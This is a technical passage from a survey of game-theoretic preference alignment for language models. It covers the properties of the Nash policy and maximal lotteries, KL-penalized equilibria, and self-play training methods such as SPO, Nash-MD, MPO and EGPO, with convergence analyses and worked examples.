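C gets the most weight, although its Borda score ties for last. In a cycle of three, each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, and A's margin over B is the widest. Only C beats A, and its margin is a third of A's margin over B, so the mixture needs three times as much C as B to avoid losing to a policy that always answers A.

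A response can lose weight by improving. If C improves against A from 0.55 to 0.60, the weights of A, B and C become 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7. C's share drops from 50% to 43% because less of it is now needed to counter A. Kim and colleagues list this as a failure of monotonicity, the requirement that moving a response up in the rankings never makes it less likely.

The guarantee also only rules out a win rate below 50%. The Nash policy ties with every mixture of A, B and C, including one that gives each equally often, while always answering A would beat that even mixture 53% of the time. If the starting model gave each response equally often, a developer who measured progress by the win rate against it would see no gain from reaching the equilibrium.

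### Winners, cycles and copies

If there is a Condorcet winner, the Nash policy always gives it. A policy that sometimes gives another response loses overall to a rival that always gives the winner, so it cannot be a Nash policy. The rival ties when both give the winner and wins more than half the time otherwise. In the colour example, where a Bradley–Terry reward ranked red first, the Nash policy always answers blue, with or without green in the pool.

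Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the Nash policy gives a single response only if that response is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise it mixes at least three responses. A mixture of two cannot be a Nash policy, because one of them would beat the other and so win more than half the time against the mixture.

When no response beats all the others, the Nash policy still avoids responses that clearly lose. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that it only gives responses from the Smith set, the smallest group in which every member beats everything outside the group. The proof uses the fact that no rival can beat a Nash policy. If a policy mixes responses from inside and outside the set, a rival can beat it by using the same mixture restricted to the set. The rival ties on average when the policy answers from inside and wins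 more than half the time when it answers from outside. If the policy answers only from outside, any member of the set beats it.

The Nash policy need not use every member of the Smith set, however. Suppose a fourth response, D, joins the example:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| **B** | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **C** | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
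| **D** | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The Smith set contains all four responses. D beats B, B beats C, C beats A and A beats D, so any smaller group would include a response that loses to one outside it. But D wins only 46% of the time against the mixture of 1/3 A, 1/6 B and 1/2 C, so that mixture remains unbeaten and the Nash policy gives D no weight. It still gives B a weight of 1/6, although D has a higher Borda score (0.483 against 0.450).

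Exact copies of a response share its weight and change nothing else, because a rival's win rate against the policy depends only on the copies' combined weight. With three copies of C, the Nash policy still gives A a third of the time and B a sixth of the time, and it can divide the remaining half among the copies in any way. Under a Bradley–Terry reward, the same copies changed the top-scoring response from A to B.

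Near-copies are less harmless because, as Halpern and colleagues note, they can change the mixture however close they are to the original. Suppose a reworded version of C does exactly as well as C against A and B, but beats C 51% of the time. The reworded version then gets the entire half of the mixture, and the original gets nothing. Users would hardly notice, since the two responses say the same thing, but the change would be large for an algorithm that tracks individual strings.

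Removing a response that the Nash policy never uses leaves the policy unbeaten, since it only takes away a possible rival. If a mixture is a Nash policy for each of two groups of raters, it is also one for the combined group, because the average of two win rates of at least one half is at least one half. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt that choosing the Nash policy is the only way to select a mixture that meets the main conditions of Arrow's impossibility theorem, adapted to random choice. Arrow's original theorem shows that no reasonable rule for ranking options can meet all of the original conditions.

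### From voting theory to language models

The mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed this idea in 1965 as a way to settle elections with no Condorcet winner, and Peter Fishburn worked out its properties in 1984 under the name maximal lotteries. Other researchers rediscovered it independently. In 2015 Dudík and colleagues called it the von Neumann winner in their work on contextual dueling bandits, where an algorithm repeatedly tries two options and observes only which one wins. Munos and colleagues made it a training target for language models in 2023 and called the approach Nash learning from human feedback. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) states that all of these are formally the same rule.

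An election has few candidates, so officials can compute the lottery exactly, and they draw from it only once. A language model draws a new answer for every user from a space too large to list, and it starts from a reference policy that already makes some answers much more likely than others.

### The KL-penalized game

Developers normally charge both players for moving away from the reference policy. With the penalty weight $\beta$, the payoff becomes

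$$P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Its form follows from the closed-form optimum for scalar rewards. If the opponent plays $\pi^*$, the win rate $P(y \succ \pi^*)$ acts as an ordinary reward, and the best reply is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\beta}$. At equilibrium, that best reply is $\pi^*$ itself:

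$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\beta}.$$

The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so solving for it requires iteration. The equilibrium for a reference policy that gives A, B and C equally often is as follows.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 16% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| 1 | 34% | 33% | 33% |

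With a large penalty, the policy stays close to the reference, so each response's win rate in the formula is close to its win rate against the reference. A has the highest of these and ranks first, as it does under Borda. C overtakes A only when $\beta$ falls below about 0.027. A developer can therefore reach the exact equilibrium of the Nash objective and still get a policy that ranks the responses much as a scalar reward would.

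The pull is stronger if the reference policy rarely gives one of the answers. If it gives C only 5% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B, the equilibrium with $\beta = 0.1$ is 73% A, 20% B and 7% C. A rival that always answers C beats this policy 52% of the time. Any rival that beats the penalized policy more than half the time must be further from the reference.

A penalty also weakens the other properties. If A and B are the only responses and A wins 65% of the time, the equilibrium policy with $\beta = 0.1$ and an even reference policy chooses A only 82% of the time, although A is the Condorcet winner. The effect of copies depends on the kind of penalty. Under a KL penalty, copies that divide the original's reference probability between them have no effect. A penalty on the sum of squared probabilities would favour copied responses, since spreading the same weight over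 several copies lowers the sum. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses such an equilibrium to rank AI agents and warns that the properties of maximal lotteries do not hold for penalties in general.

### Whether to randomize

A mixed policy may give two users different answers to the same question. Whichever answer a user gets, the judge prefers some other one, because the guarantee applies to the average over samples, not to each answer.

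Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that any fixed answer would be arbitrary. Suppose three people rank three colours so that each colour comes first, second and third once. Nothing in their preferences favours one colour, and the Nash policy chooses each colour a third of the time.

This reply is convincing when the cycle reflects real disagreement, especially on matters of taste. It is weaker when the cycle comes from errors, because the policy then sometimes gives worse answers for no good reason. A small panel of raters can also cause needless mixing. In Liu and colleagues' model, a panel can lack a Condorcet winner even when the whole population has one, so a Nash policy based on the panel's majority votes may mix answers where one based on everyone's preferences would not.

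Munos and colleagues also argue that the Nash policy responds smoothly to changes in the population. In their example, each of three groups cares about only one of the three pairs of responses, and together their preferences form a cycle. If the groups are almost equal in size, the Nash policy gives each response about a third of the time. A small shift in group sizes changes those shares slightly, but it can completely change a policy trained on a scalar reward.

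However, the Nash policy jumps when a cycle breaks. Suppose C's win rate against A in the running example falls to 50.1%. The Nash policy then gives C 60% of the time and A 40%. If the rate falls to 49.9%, A becomes the Condorcet winner and the policy always gives A. The jump is even larger with only two responses. Kim and colleagues show that the Nash policy then switches completely from one response to the other when the majority changes. The KL penalty smooths out these jumps but makes the policy depend on the reference policy.

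### Strength of preference

The judge's win rates do not directly measure how strongly each user prefers an answer. If 51% of users slightly prefer one answer and 49% strongly prefer the other, the Nash policy may always give the first. Gölz and colleagues provide the best reply to this objection, a bound on how much average utility the policy can lose, assuming that choices are noisy.

The proof is short. Let $\pi_N$ be the Nash policy, $\pi^\dagger$ the allowed policy with the highest average utility, and $U$ the average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against $\pi^\dagger$, and the upper bound on win rates used earlier for Borda applies to policies as well:

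$$0 \le P(\pi_N \succ \pi^\dagger) - \tfrac12 \le \eta\big(L\,U(\pi_N) - \ell\,U(\pi^\dagger)\big).$$

Therefore $U(\pi^\dagger) \le (L/\ell)\,U(\pi_N) = D\,U(\pi_N)$, with $D \approx 2.34$ at the 1% error rate used earlier. The only property of the KL limit that the proof uses is that the set of allowed policies is closed and convex, so it also covers other limits on distance from the reference with this property. For the penalized game, the same bound holds against every policy that is no further from the reference than the equilibrium.

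The assumption about noise is essential. Suppose 51% of users value response Y at 0.01 and X at 0, and the other 49% value X at 1 and Y at 0. If everyone always picks the response they value more, Y wins 51% of the time. The Nash policy then always outputs Y, which has an average utility of about 0.005, while X has 0.49. Under the noise assumption, with the same 1% error rate as before, users in the first group pick Y only 51% of the time because they are nearly indifferent. The second group picks Y 1% of the time. Y then wins about 27% of comparisons, and the Nash policy correctly outputs X.

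Weak preferences therefore have to show up as inconsistent choices. That is plausible for people who compare answers quickly. A language-model judge, however, may choose as consistently when the difference is trivial as when it is important. If so, its win rates carry little information about utility, and the bound does not apply.

### Minority shares

When two responses are almost tied, the Nash policy still always gives the one with slightly more support. Kim and colleagues object that nearly half the population then never gets the response it prefers. They propose that a response's probability be at least roughly proportional to the share of people who rank it first.

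The simplest proportional rule is to pick a person at random and return that person's favourite response, but pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to do this. If half the population ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. The two populations therefore have the same preference function, even though the favourites are A and C in the first and B and C in the second.

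Pairwise comparisons do limit how many raters can rank each response first, and Kim and colleagues use these limits to build a policy that is approximately proportional. In the running example, everyone who ranks C first must prefer it to B, so if each rater has a consistent ranking, at most 40% rank C first. The Nash policy nevertheless gives C 50% of the time. Its probabilities ensure that no rival is preferred to the mixture more than half the time, and they don't measure how many raters favor each response.

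Proportionality also has drawbacks. A rule that considers only first choices gives no weight to an answer that everyone ranks a close second. Proportionality also conflicts with always choosing the Condorcet winner. When preferences split 60–40 between two answers, proportionality requires a mixture, while the Condorcet rule requires the majority's answer alone. Kim and colleagues accept this conflict and offer a setting that moves the policy gradually between the two. Proportionality seems hard to justify for a question with a correct answer, since it gives a mistaken minority its share, but the case for it is much stronger on contested questions of value.

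### Other payoffs

The game's payoff can also be a function $\Psi$ of the win probability. Zhang and Ranganath see no obvious reason to consider only the raw probability, and point out that serving people's preferences need not be a constant-sum contest. Shi and colleagues determine which functions preserve the properties above when the first player maximizes the average of $\Psi(P(y \succ y'))$ and the opponent minimizes it. They assume no ties and, for the second and third conditions, that $\Psi$ is continuous at one half.

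| Property | Condition on $\Psi$, for every $t > \tfrac12$ |
|---|---|
| **Always gives a Condorcet winner if there is one** | $\Psi(1-t) < \Psi(\tfrac12) \le \Psi(t)$ |
| **Also mixes if there is none** | in addition, $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) \ge 2\Psi(\tfrac12)$ |
| **Also stays inside the Smith set** | in addition, $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12)$ |

The first condition is easy to meet. A preference model can get every probability wrong and still lead to the Condorcet winner, provided it puts each pair's probability on the correct side of one half. The third condition requires a gain for one response to be an equal loss for the other. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use do not guarantee this, because the probability that one response beats another and the probability of the reverse need not sum to one. Averaging over both orders of presentation fixes this.

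Log-odds meet all three conditions. With log-odds as the payoff, the game reduces to maximizing the reward when the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. In the running example, log-odds barely change the mixture, giving A 33%, B 16% and C 51%. A payoff that depends only on which response wins the majority gives each response a third. This payoff is not continuous at one half, but it also keeps the policy inside the Smith set. The properties therefore limit where the weight can go but do not determine a unique mixture.

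The logarithm of the win probability, $\Psi(t) = \log t$, meets only the first condition and can give a strange solution. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and all three beat D 51% of the time. The log payoff penalizes lopsided losses so heavily that the only solution is to always answer D, even though D narrowly loses to every other response.

Shi and colleagues consider target policies that assign every response a positive probability, such as one that produces two responses in the same ratio as the judge's odds between them. They prove that no smooth payoff based only on the ratio of two responses' target probabilities can make every such target the unique equilibrium. A payoff that also depends on the total number of possible responses could do so, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown.

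The theorem concerns games without a penalty, and a KL penalty spreads the weight across responses. For two responses and an even reference policy, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's at the penalized equilibrium is $e^{m/\beta}$, where $m$ is the winner's margin over one half and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. With $\beta$ at 0.24, the policy reproduces a 65–35 preference split, but it turns a 90–10 split into 84–16. No single penalty weight therefore makes the policy proportional to the preferences on every prompt.

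## Self-play dynamics: when the average converges and when the final policy does

The simplest form of self-play repeatedly shifts the policy towards the responses that beat it. If the Nash equilibrium gives every response some probability, the policy moves around the equilibrium without settling. The average of the policies over training still approaches the equilibrium, and several changes to the update make the final policy converge as well.

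### The exponential update

At each step, self-play measures every response's win rate against the current policy and updates

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Researchers call this rule Hedge, multiplicative weights or online mirror descent, depending on their field.

In the example with $P(A \succ B) = 0.65$, $P(B \succ C) = 0.60$ and $P(C \succ A) = 0.55$, suppose the policy starts uniform. The win rates are then 0.533 for A and 0.483 for B and C. A large step size, $\eta = 10$, makes the movement easy to see. After one step, A's probability has grown by a factor of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ relative to each of the others, and the policy is 45% A, 27% B and 27% C. The larger share of A raises C's win rate, because C beats A, and lowers B's. By step 3, C has the highest win rate. The policy then shifts toward C, which raises B's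 win rate, and later toward B, which raises A's. The table shows the start and the steps at which a response peaks.

| Step | A | B | C | Best rival and its win rate | KL distance from the Nash policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | A, 53.3% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 63.6% | 9.3% | 27.1% | C, 52.2% | 0.19 |
| 11 | 8.1% | 6.7% | 85.2% | B, 57.3% | 0.36 |
| 16 | 12.7% | 72.7% | 14.6% | A, 60.2% | 0.69 |
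| 21 | 93.8% | 0.8% | 5.4% | C, 54.6% | 1.28 |

The policy favors A again after 21 steps, but with 94% probability instead of 64%. The last column is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t)$, where $\pi^*$ is the Nash policy, which puts probability 1/3 on A, 1/6 on B and 1/2 on C.

Researchers more often report the duality gap, which compares how well the best opponent does against a policy with how badly the policy does against its worst opponent:

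$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \min_{\pi''} P(\pi \succ \pi'') = 2\Big(\max_y P(y \succ \pi) - \tfrac12\Big).$$

The gap is zero only for a Nash policy, but a single reading can mislead about how close a policy is to equilibrium. The gap is 0.20 at step 16 and 0.09 at step 21, even though the policy is further from equilibrium in KL distance at step 21. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found the gap noisy in their simulations and base their analysis on the KL distance.

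### Why the policy never gets closer

Suppose the Nash policy $\pi^*$ gives every response some probability. Let $m_t(y) = P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12$ be the margin of $y$ over the current policy. Using margins instead of win rates leaves the update unchanged, so

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta m_t(y)}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\big[e^{\eta m_t(y)}\big].$$

1. Taking logarithms and averaging over $\pi^*$ gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) = \log Z_t - \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}[m_t(y)]$.
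2. Every response wins exactly half the time against $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ ties with $\pi_t$ and the last term is zero.
3. By Jensen's inequality, $\log Z_t \ge \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}[m_t(y)]$, and the right side is zero because $\pi_t$ ties with itself.

The distance therefore never shrinks. If $\pi_t$ gives every response nonzero probability, the distance grows at every step unless $\pi_t$ is an equilibrium, because Jensen's inequality is strict when the margins differ.

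Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. Near the equilibrium in the example, a full loop takes about $126/\eta$ steps. The KL distance grows by about 37% per loop with $\eta = 1$ and 3% with $\eta = 0.1$, so with small steps the policy almost retraces the same loop.

The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. If there is a Condorcet winner, the term in step 2 is positive whenever the policy puts any probability on other responses, and it outweighs $\log Z_t$ if the steps are small enough. The policy then converges to the winner, so circling is a problem for prompts without one.

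### Why the average still converges

Let $\bar\pi_T$ be the policy that picks one of the first $T$ policies at random and answers with it. Adding up the logarithm of the update over $T$ steps gives

$$\log \pi_T(y) = \log \pi_0(y) + \eta \sum_{t<T} m_t(y) - \sum_{t<T} \log Z_t.$$

The left side is at most zero, and a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) gives $\log Z_t \le \eta^2/8$. The average of the margins $m_t(y)$ is the margin of $y$ over $\bar\pi_T$, so

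$$P(y \succ \bar\pi_T) - \tfrac12 \le \frac{\log(1/\pi_0(y))}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8}.$$

For $n$ responses, a uniform initial policy and the best $\eta$, the right side is $\sqrt{\log n/(2T)}$. With three responses and 10,000 steps, no rival beats the average policy more than 50.8% of the time.

This is an example of a more general argument about regret, which is how much better the best fixed response would have done than the learner over the whole run. In self-play the learner's win rate is always one half. If its regret per step goes to zero, no fixed response can have won much more than half the time against the sequence of policies, so no fixed response can beat the average of those policies by much.

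In the run above, the average of the 22 policies from steps 0 to 21 is 39% A, 20% B and 41% C. The strongest opponent beats this average 51.0% of the time, while C wins 54.6% of the time against the policy at step 21.

### One player is enough

The traditional way to find an equilibrium is to train two policies against each other, which doubles the memory and tends to be unstable with neural networks. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy et al., 2024) proves that a preference game needs only one policy. Suppose both players start with the same policy and use the same learning rule. Because $P(y \succ y') + P(y' \succ y) = 1$, each response has the same margin for both players, so they make the same update and stay identical. A single policy playing against itself therefore follows the same path as the pair. Its average converges to an equilibrium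 at the rate of whatever no-regret method the developer uses.

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) turns self-play into ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy generates several outputs, the judge compares them, and each output's share of wins is its reward. Unlike a fixed reward model, this reward function changes as the policy changes. When the policy responds to prompts, outputs are comparable only if they answer the same prompt, so SPO samples at least two responses per prompt and rewards each by its average win rate against the others.

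Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on two problems with cyclic preferences. In one, they pooled three groups of raters, each of which cared about only one of the three pairs of options. They varied the group sizes, trained for 50 million steps and recorded how often the policy chose each option over the whole run. SPO's averages matched the Nash policy almost exactly. A Bradley–Terry reward model, which they kept refitting during training, typically led the policy to a single option. Refitting the reward model more often should in theory make it behave more like SPO, but training became unstable when they tried this.

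In the other test, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a plane, and the judge compared only its final positions. Each position lost to positions up to 45 degrees ahead of it around the circle, and within a slice the judge preferred the position further from the centre. By symmetry, the equilibrium covers all directions evenly. The robot matched this on average by sweeping round in circles of radius 10 throughout training. Stopping the run would leave a robot that favoured whichever direction it had reached, and a rival slightly further round would beat it.

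These experiments agree with the theorem about averages, but they give no reason to expect a good final policy. The practical version of SPO returns whichever policy from training does best on validation data, rather than the average, and the theorem doesn't cover that choice.

### Why averaging is awkward for a language model

To use the average policy, a developer would have to keep every checkpoint, choose one at random for each prompt and generate the whole response with it. Munos and colleagues point out that storing and sampling from several large models takes substantial resources. Most training runs also have few rounds, and with three rounds, a third of the answers would come from the first policy.

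A product normally ships one set of weights, and merging the checkpoints into one is hard. If one checkpoint always answers A and another always answers C, an equal mixture gives each answer half the time, but a network with the average of their weights may do something else entirely. Averaging the checkpoints' next-token probabilities in fixed proportions also fails to reproduce the mixture, because the proportions would have to shift during the response towards the checkpoints most likely to have written the text so far. A developer could train a new model to imitate the mixture, but that would take another training run and add its own errors.

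Munos and colleagues tried a substitute that takes little compute, called Nash-EMA, in which the opponent's weights are a moving average of the policy's past weights. On a summarization task, the averaged policy won 48% of comparisons against the final policy at one averaging speed and 66% at another, so averaging did not reliably help.

### Damping the cycle with a reference policy

The KL penalty that developers already use pulls the policy back towards the reference, which can turn the outward spiral into an inward one. Near the equilibrium in the example, each exponential update turns the policy's deviation by about $0.05\eta$ radians and stretches it slightly. A penalty of weight $\beta$ shrinks the deviation by a factor of $1 - \eta\beta$ before the turn. The spiral goes inward if

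$$(1 - \eta\beta)^2 + (0.05\eta)^2 < 1.$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, this holds for $\eta$ below about 7.7. The limit is the equilibrium of the penalized game, not of the original game.

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues introduced, adds a second change. It first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference,

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta},$$

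and then updates from this mixture, using win rates against the mixture instead of against the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}.$$

If $\pi^*_\beta$ is the penalized equilibrium, every step satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \le (1 - \eta\beta)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta \,\|\, \pi_t) + 2\eta^2.$$

With a fixed step size $\eta$, the bound on the final policy's distance from the penalized equilibrium falls quickly but levels off at $2\eta/\beta$. With a step size that shrinks as $2/(\beta(t+2))$, the bound after $T$ updates is $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.01 then takes about 80,000 updates for $\beta = 0.1$ and 8 million for $\beta = 0.01$.

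Nash-MD's advantage over ordinary self-play with a penalty is partly a stronger convergence guarantee. Munos and colleagues note that a related algorithm, which uses win rates against the current policy, also converges to the penalized equilibrium, but at a speed that depends on the smallest probability the reference policy gives to any response. That probability is tiny for a language model, and Nash-MD's bound does not depend on it.

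In the summarization experiment, a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the results. With a mixing weight of 0.125 on the reference, Nash-MD won 59% of comparisons against pure self-play and 60% against a policy trained on a reward model. A policy trained only to beat the starting model won 21% of comparisons against self-play. The mixing weight was constant in these runs, whereas the theorem ties it to the step size. Munos and colleagues did not tune each method separately, and they present the results as an illustration, not as proof that Nash-MD is better.

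### Moving the reference

To reach the original equilibrium, a developer can solve a penalized game, make its solution the new reference, and repeat. This is a proximal-point method. If the penalty weight is $\alpha$, stage $n$ ends at

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{n-1}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi_n)/\alpha}.$$

The formula looks like the exponential update with $\eta = 1/\alpha$, but the win rates are against the new policy $\pi_n$ instead of the old one. This reverses the inequality in the cycling proof. Writing $m_n$ for the margins over $\pi_n$, the change in KL distance from the Nash policy is now

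$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_n}\big[e^{-m_n(y)/\alpha}\big] \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_n}[m_n(y)] = 0.$$

In the example, one stage from the uniform policy with $\alpha = 0.1$ reduces the KL distance from 0.087 to 0.065, while one exponential update with $\eta = 10$ raises it to 0.116. But each stage requires solving a game, because $\pi_n$ appears on both sides of the formula.

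In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) solve each stage with magnetic mirror descent, which penalizes moving away from both the reference (the "magnet") and the current policy. Within a stage, the KL distance to the penalized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least $1 + \eta\alpha$ per step, provided $\eta$ is small enough relative to $\alpha$. They also prove that each new reference is closer to the original equilibrium than the last and that the sequence converges to it, but their main theorems give no overall rate. One later paper lists the method's convergence to the original equilibrium as asymptotic only, while another, by Chen and colleagues, lists about $1/\delta^2$ steps to reach a duality gap of $\delta$.

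The implementation of Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) departs from this theory in a way that matters for cycles. To save memory, it replaces the reference and the opponent together, so both stay fixed during a stage. The policy then learns to beat a frozen copy of itself, subject to a penalty for leaving that copy. If the stage runs to convergence, the result is

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{n-1}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi_{n-1})/\alpha},$$

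which is the ordinary exponential update with $\eta = 1/\alpha$. The cycling proof applies to it, and the convergence theorem doesn't.

Wang and colleagues report that three rounds of MPO steadily improved the safety of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. GPT-4o preferred its answers to the starting model's 51.8% of the time after one round, 69.9% after two and 79.5% after three. The remaining comparisons were mostly ties, and losses fell to a tenth. Keeping the reference fixed gave clearly worse results. That comparison doesn't show that MPO gets closer to an equilibrium, because moving the reference also lets the policy move further from its starting point, which would help even if the judge's preferences had no cycles.

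### Looking one step ahead

A cheaper way to imitate the proximal method is to guess the next policy. An extragradient method takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, and then goes back and takes the real step with those win rates:

$$\pi_{t+1/2}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_{t+1/2})}.$$

In the example, the trial step from the uniform policy shifts weight to A. Against the trial policy, C does better than B, so the real step gives 45% A, 23% B and 32% C. The KL distance falls from 0.087 to 0.066, almost as far as with the exact proximal step.

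Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, add the KL penalty by starting both steps from Nash-MD's geometric mixture. With exact win rates, the final policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta \,\|\, \pi_T) \le (1 - \eta\beta)^T\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

EGPO's bound goes to zero, unlike Nash-MD's bound with a fixed step size. With a uniform reference policy and a penalty proportional to $\varepsilon$, EGPO also reaches a duality gap of $\varepsilon$ in the original game, in a number of steps that grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$.

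The theorem requires a step size of at most $1/(\beta + 2n + 1)$ for $n$ possible responses. With $\beta = 0.1$ and three responses, cutting the distance by a factor of 1,000 takes about 490 steps. With 1,000 responses it takes about 138,000, and a language model has far more possible responses. The result explains why the method doesn't spiral outward, but it gives little indication of how long training a language model would take.

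Noise in the win rates doesn't change the convergence rate, but it adds a floor of $4\sigma^2 \log(3n)/\beta$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the estimates. If each win rate comes from $k$ independent comparisons, the floor for three responses and $\beta = 0.1$ is about $22/k$. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 would take about 2,200 comparisons per response at every half-step.

Zhou and colleagues also show how to run EGPO with single gradient steps. Most earlier methods define each new policy as the solution of an inner optimization problem, which developers solve only approximately in practice. EGPO uses a regression loss whose gradient equals the theoretical update, provided the training pairs are sampled uniformly from all possible responses. Uniformly random text would be gibberish, so in their experiments they sampled from the current policy at a high temperature instead.

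In simulations with small preference tables, EGPO's advantage was largest with the weakest penalty, $\beta = 0.01$. With stronger penalties, ordinary self-play on the penalized game did about as well, as the calculation for the inward spiral suggests. Zhou and colleagues then trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on safety prompts, with another Gemma model as the judge. EGPO's two best checkpoints beat the reference policy about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for Nash-MD and 70% to 72% for MPO. They won 51% to 53% of direct comparisons with MPO.

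They describe the judge as non-transitive because MPO did worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but beat Nash-MD head to head. MPO beat both, so the three policies don't form a cycle. The result departs only slightly from Bradley–Terry, and the experiment doesn't show how EGPO handles a judge whose preferences between policies are cyclic.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) extends the extragradient guarantee to games in which players care about more than their average win rate, for example by giving extra weight to their worst outcomes. One player is still enough, but the extra weight reduces the stabilizing effect of the KL penalty, so the penalty must be large enough to compensate.

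### Optimistic updates

Extragradient methods measure win rates twice per update. Optimistic methods save one measurement by reusing the previous win rates for the trial step:

$$\pi_{t+1/2}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_{t-1/2})}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_{t+1/2})}.$$

Chen and colleagues prove that this method reaches the original equilibrium without any penalty. After a burn-in period, the KL distance shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The step size times the largest margin must be below one half, which in the example means $\eta$ below 3.3. With $\eta = 3$, the distance near the equilibrium falls by about 2.3% per step.

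The theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. The three-response example meets this condition, but adding a response that loses to the Nash mixture breaks it. The condition is very unlikely to hold over all the strings a language model could write, since most are nonsense that would have zero probability in any equilibrium. An earlier result by Wei and colleagues (2020) assumes a unique equilibrium instead, but its bounds are exponentially worse.

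The speed also depends on the equilibrium's rarest response. If its probability is $\varepsilon$, the guaranteed rate is proportional to $\varepsilon^3$, and the bound on the burn-in can grow as $1/\varepsilon^6$. The burn-in can be long because a response that the equilibrium needs may have become extremely rare, and its probability must grow back before the policy can settle. Chen and colleagues don't think their bounds are tight, but they cite a 2024 result that the final policy of this and similar methods can converge arbitrarily slowly, even in games with two actions per player.

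Chen and colleagues tested the method on random games with 10 responses and, using neural networks, on games with 100. It converged steadily in the smaller games and did better than the alternatives in the larger ones. MPO and two other methods with an inner optimization problem failed to converge with ten inner steps per update. Chen and colleagues did not have the resources to try the method on a language model.

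| Method | What converges | Which equilibrium | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SPO** | Average policy | Original | Gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Any no-regret learning rule |
| **Nash-MD** | Final policy | Penalized | KL distance at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$ | Exact win rates, separate probability for each response |
| **MPO** | Final policy | Penalized within a stage, original over many stages | Constant factor per step within a stage | Nearly exact solution of each stage |
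| **EGPO** | Final policy | Penalized, or original with a small penalty | Constant factor per step; about $1/\varepsilon$ steps for the original | Step size shrinks with the number of responses; uniform reference for the original |
| **Optimistic updates** | Final policy | Original | Constant factor per step after burn-in | Exact win rates, an equilibrium that uses every response |

The table's guarantees for final policies all assume that each response's probability can be adjusted separately. In a neural network, raising the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others, so none of these guarantees carries over directly.

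### Learning from sampled comparisons

Computing a response's exact win rate requires comparing it with everything the policy might say. In practice, the judge compares it with only a few samples. This changes little for the average policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that the gap still shrinks at about $1/\sqrt{T}$ when the judge compares only one pair at each step.

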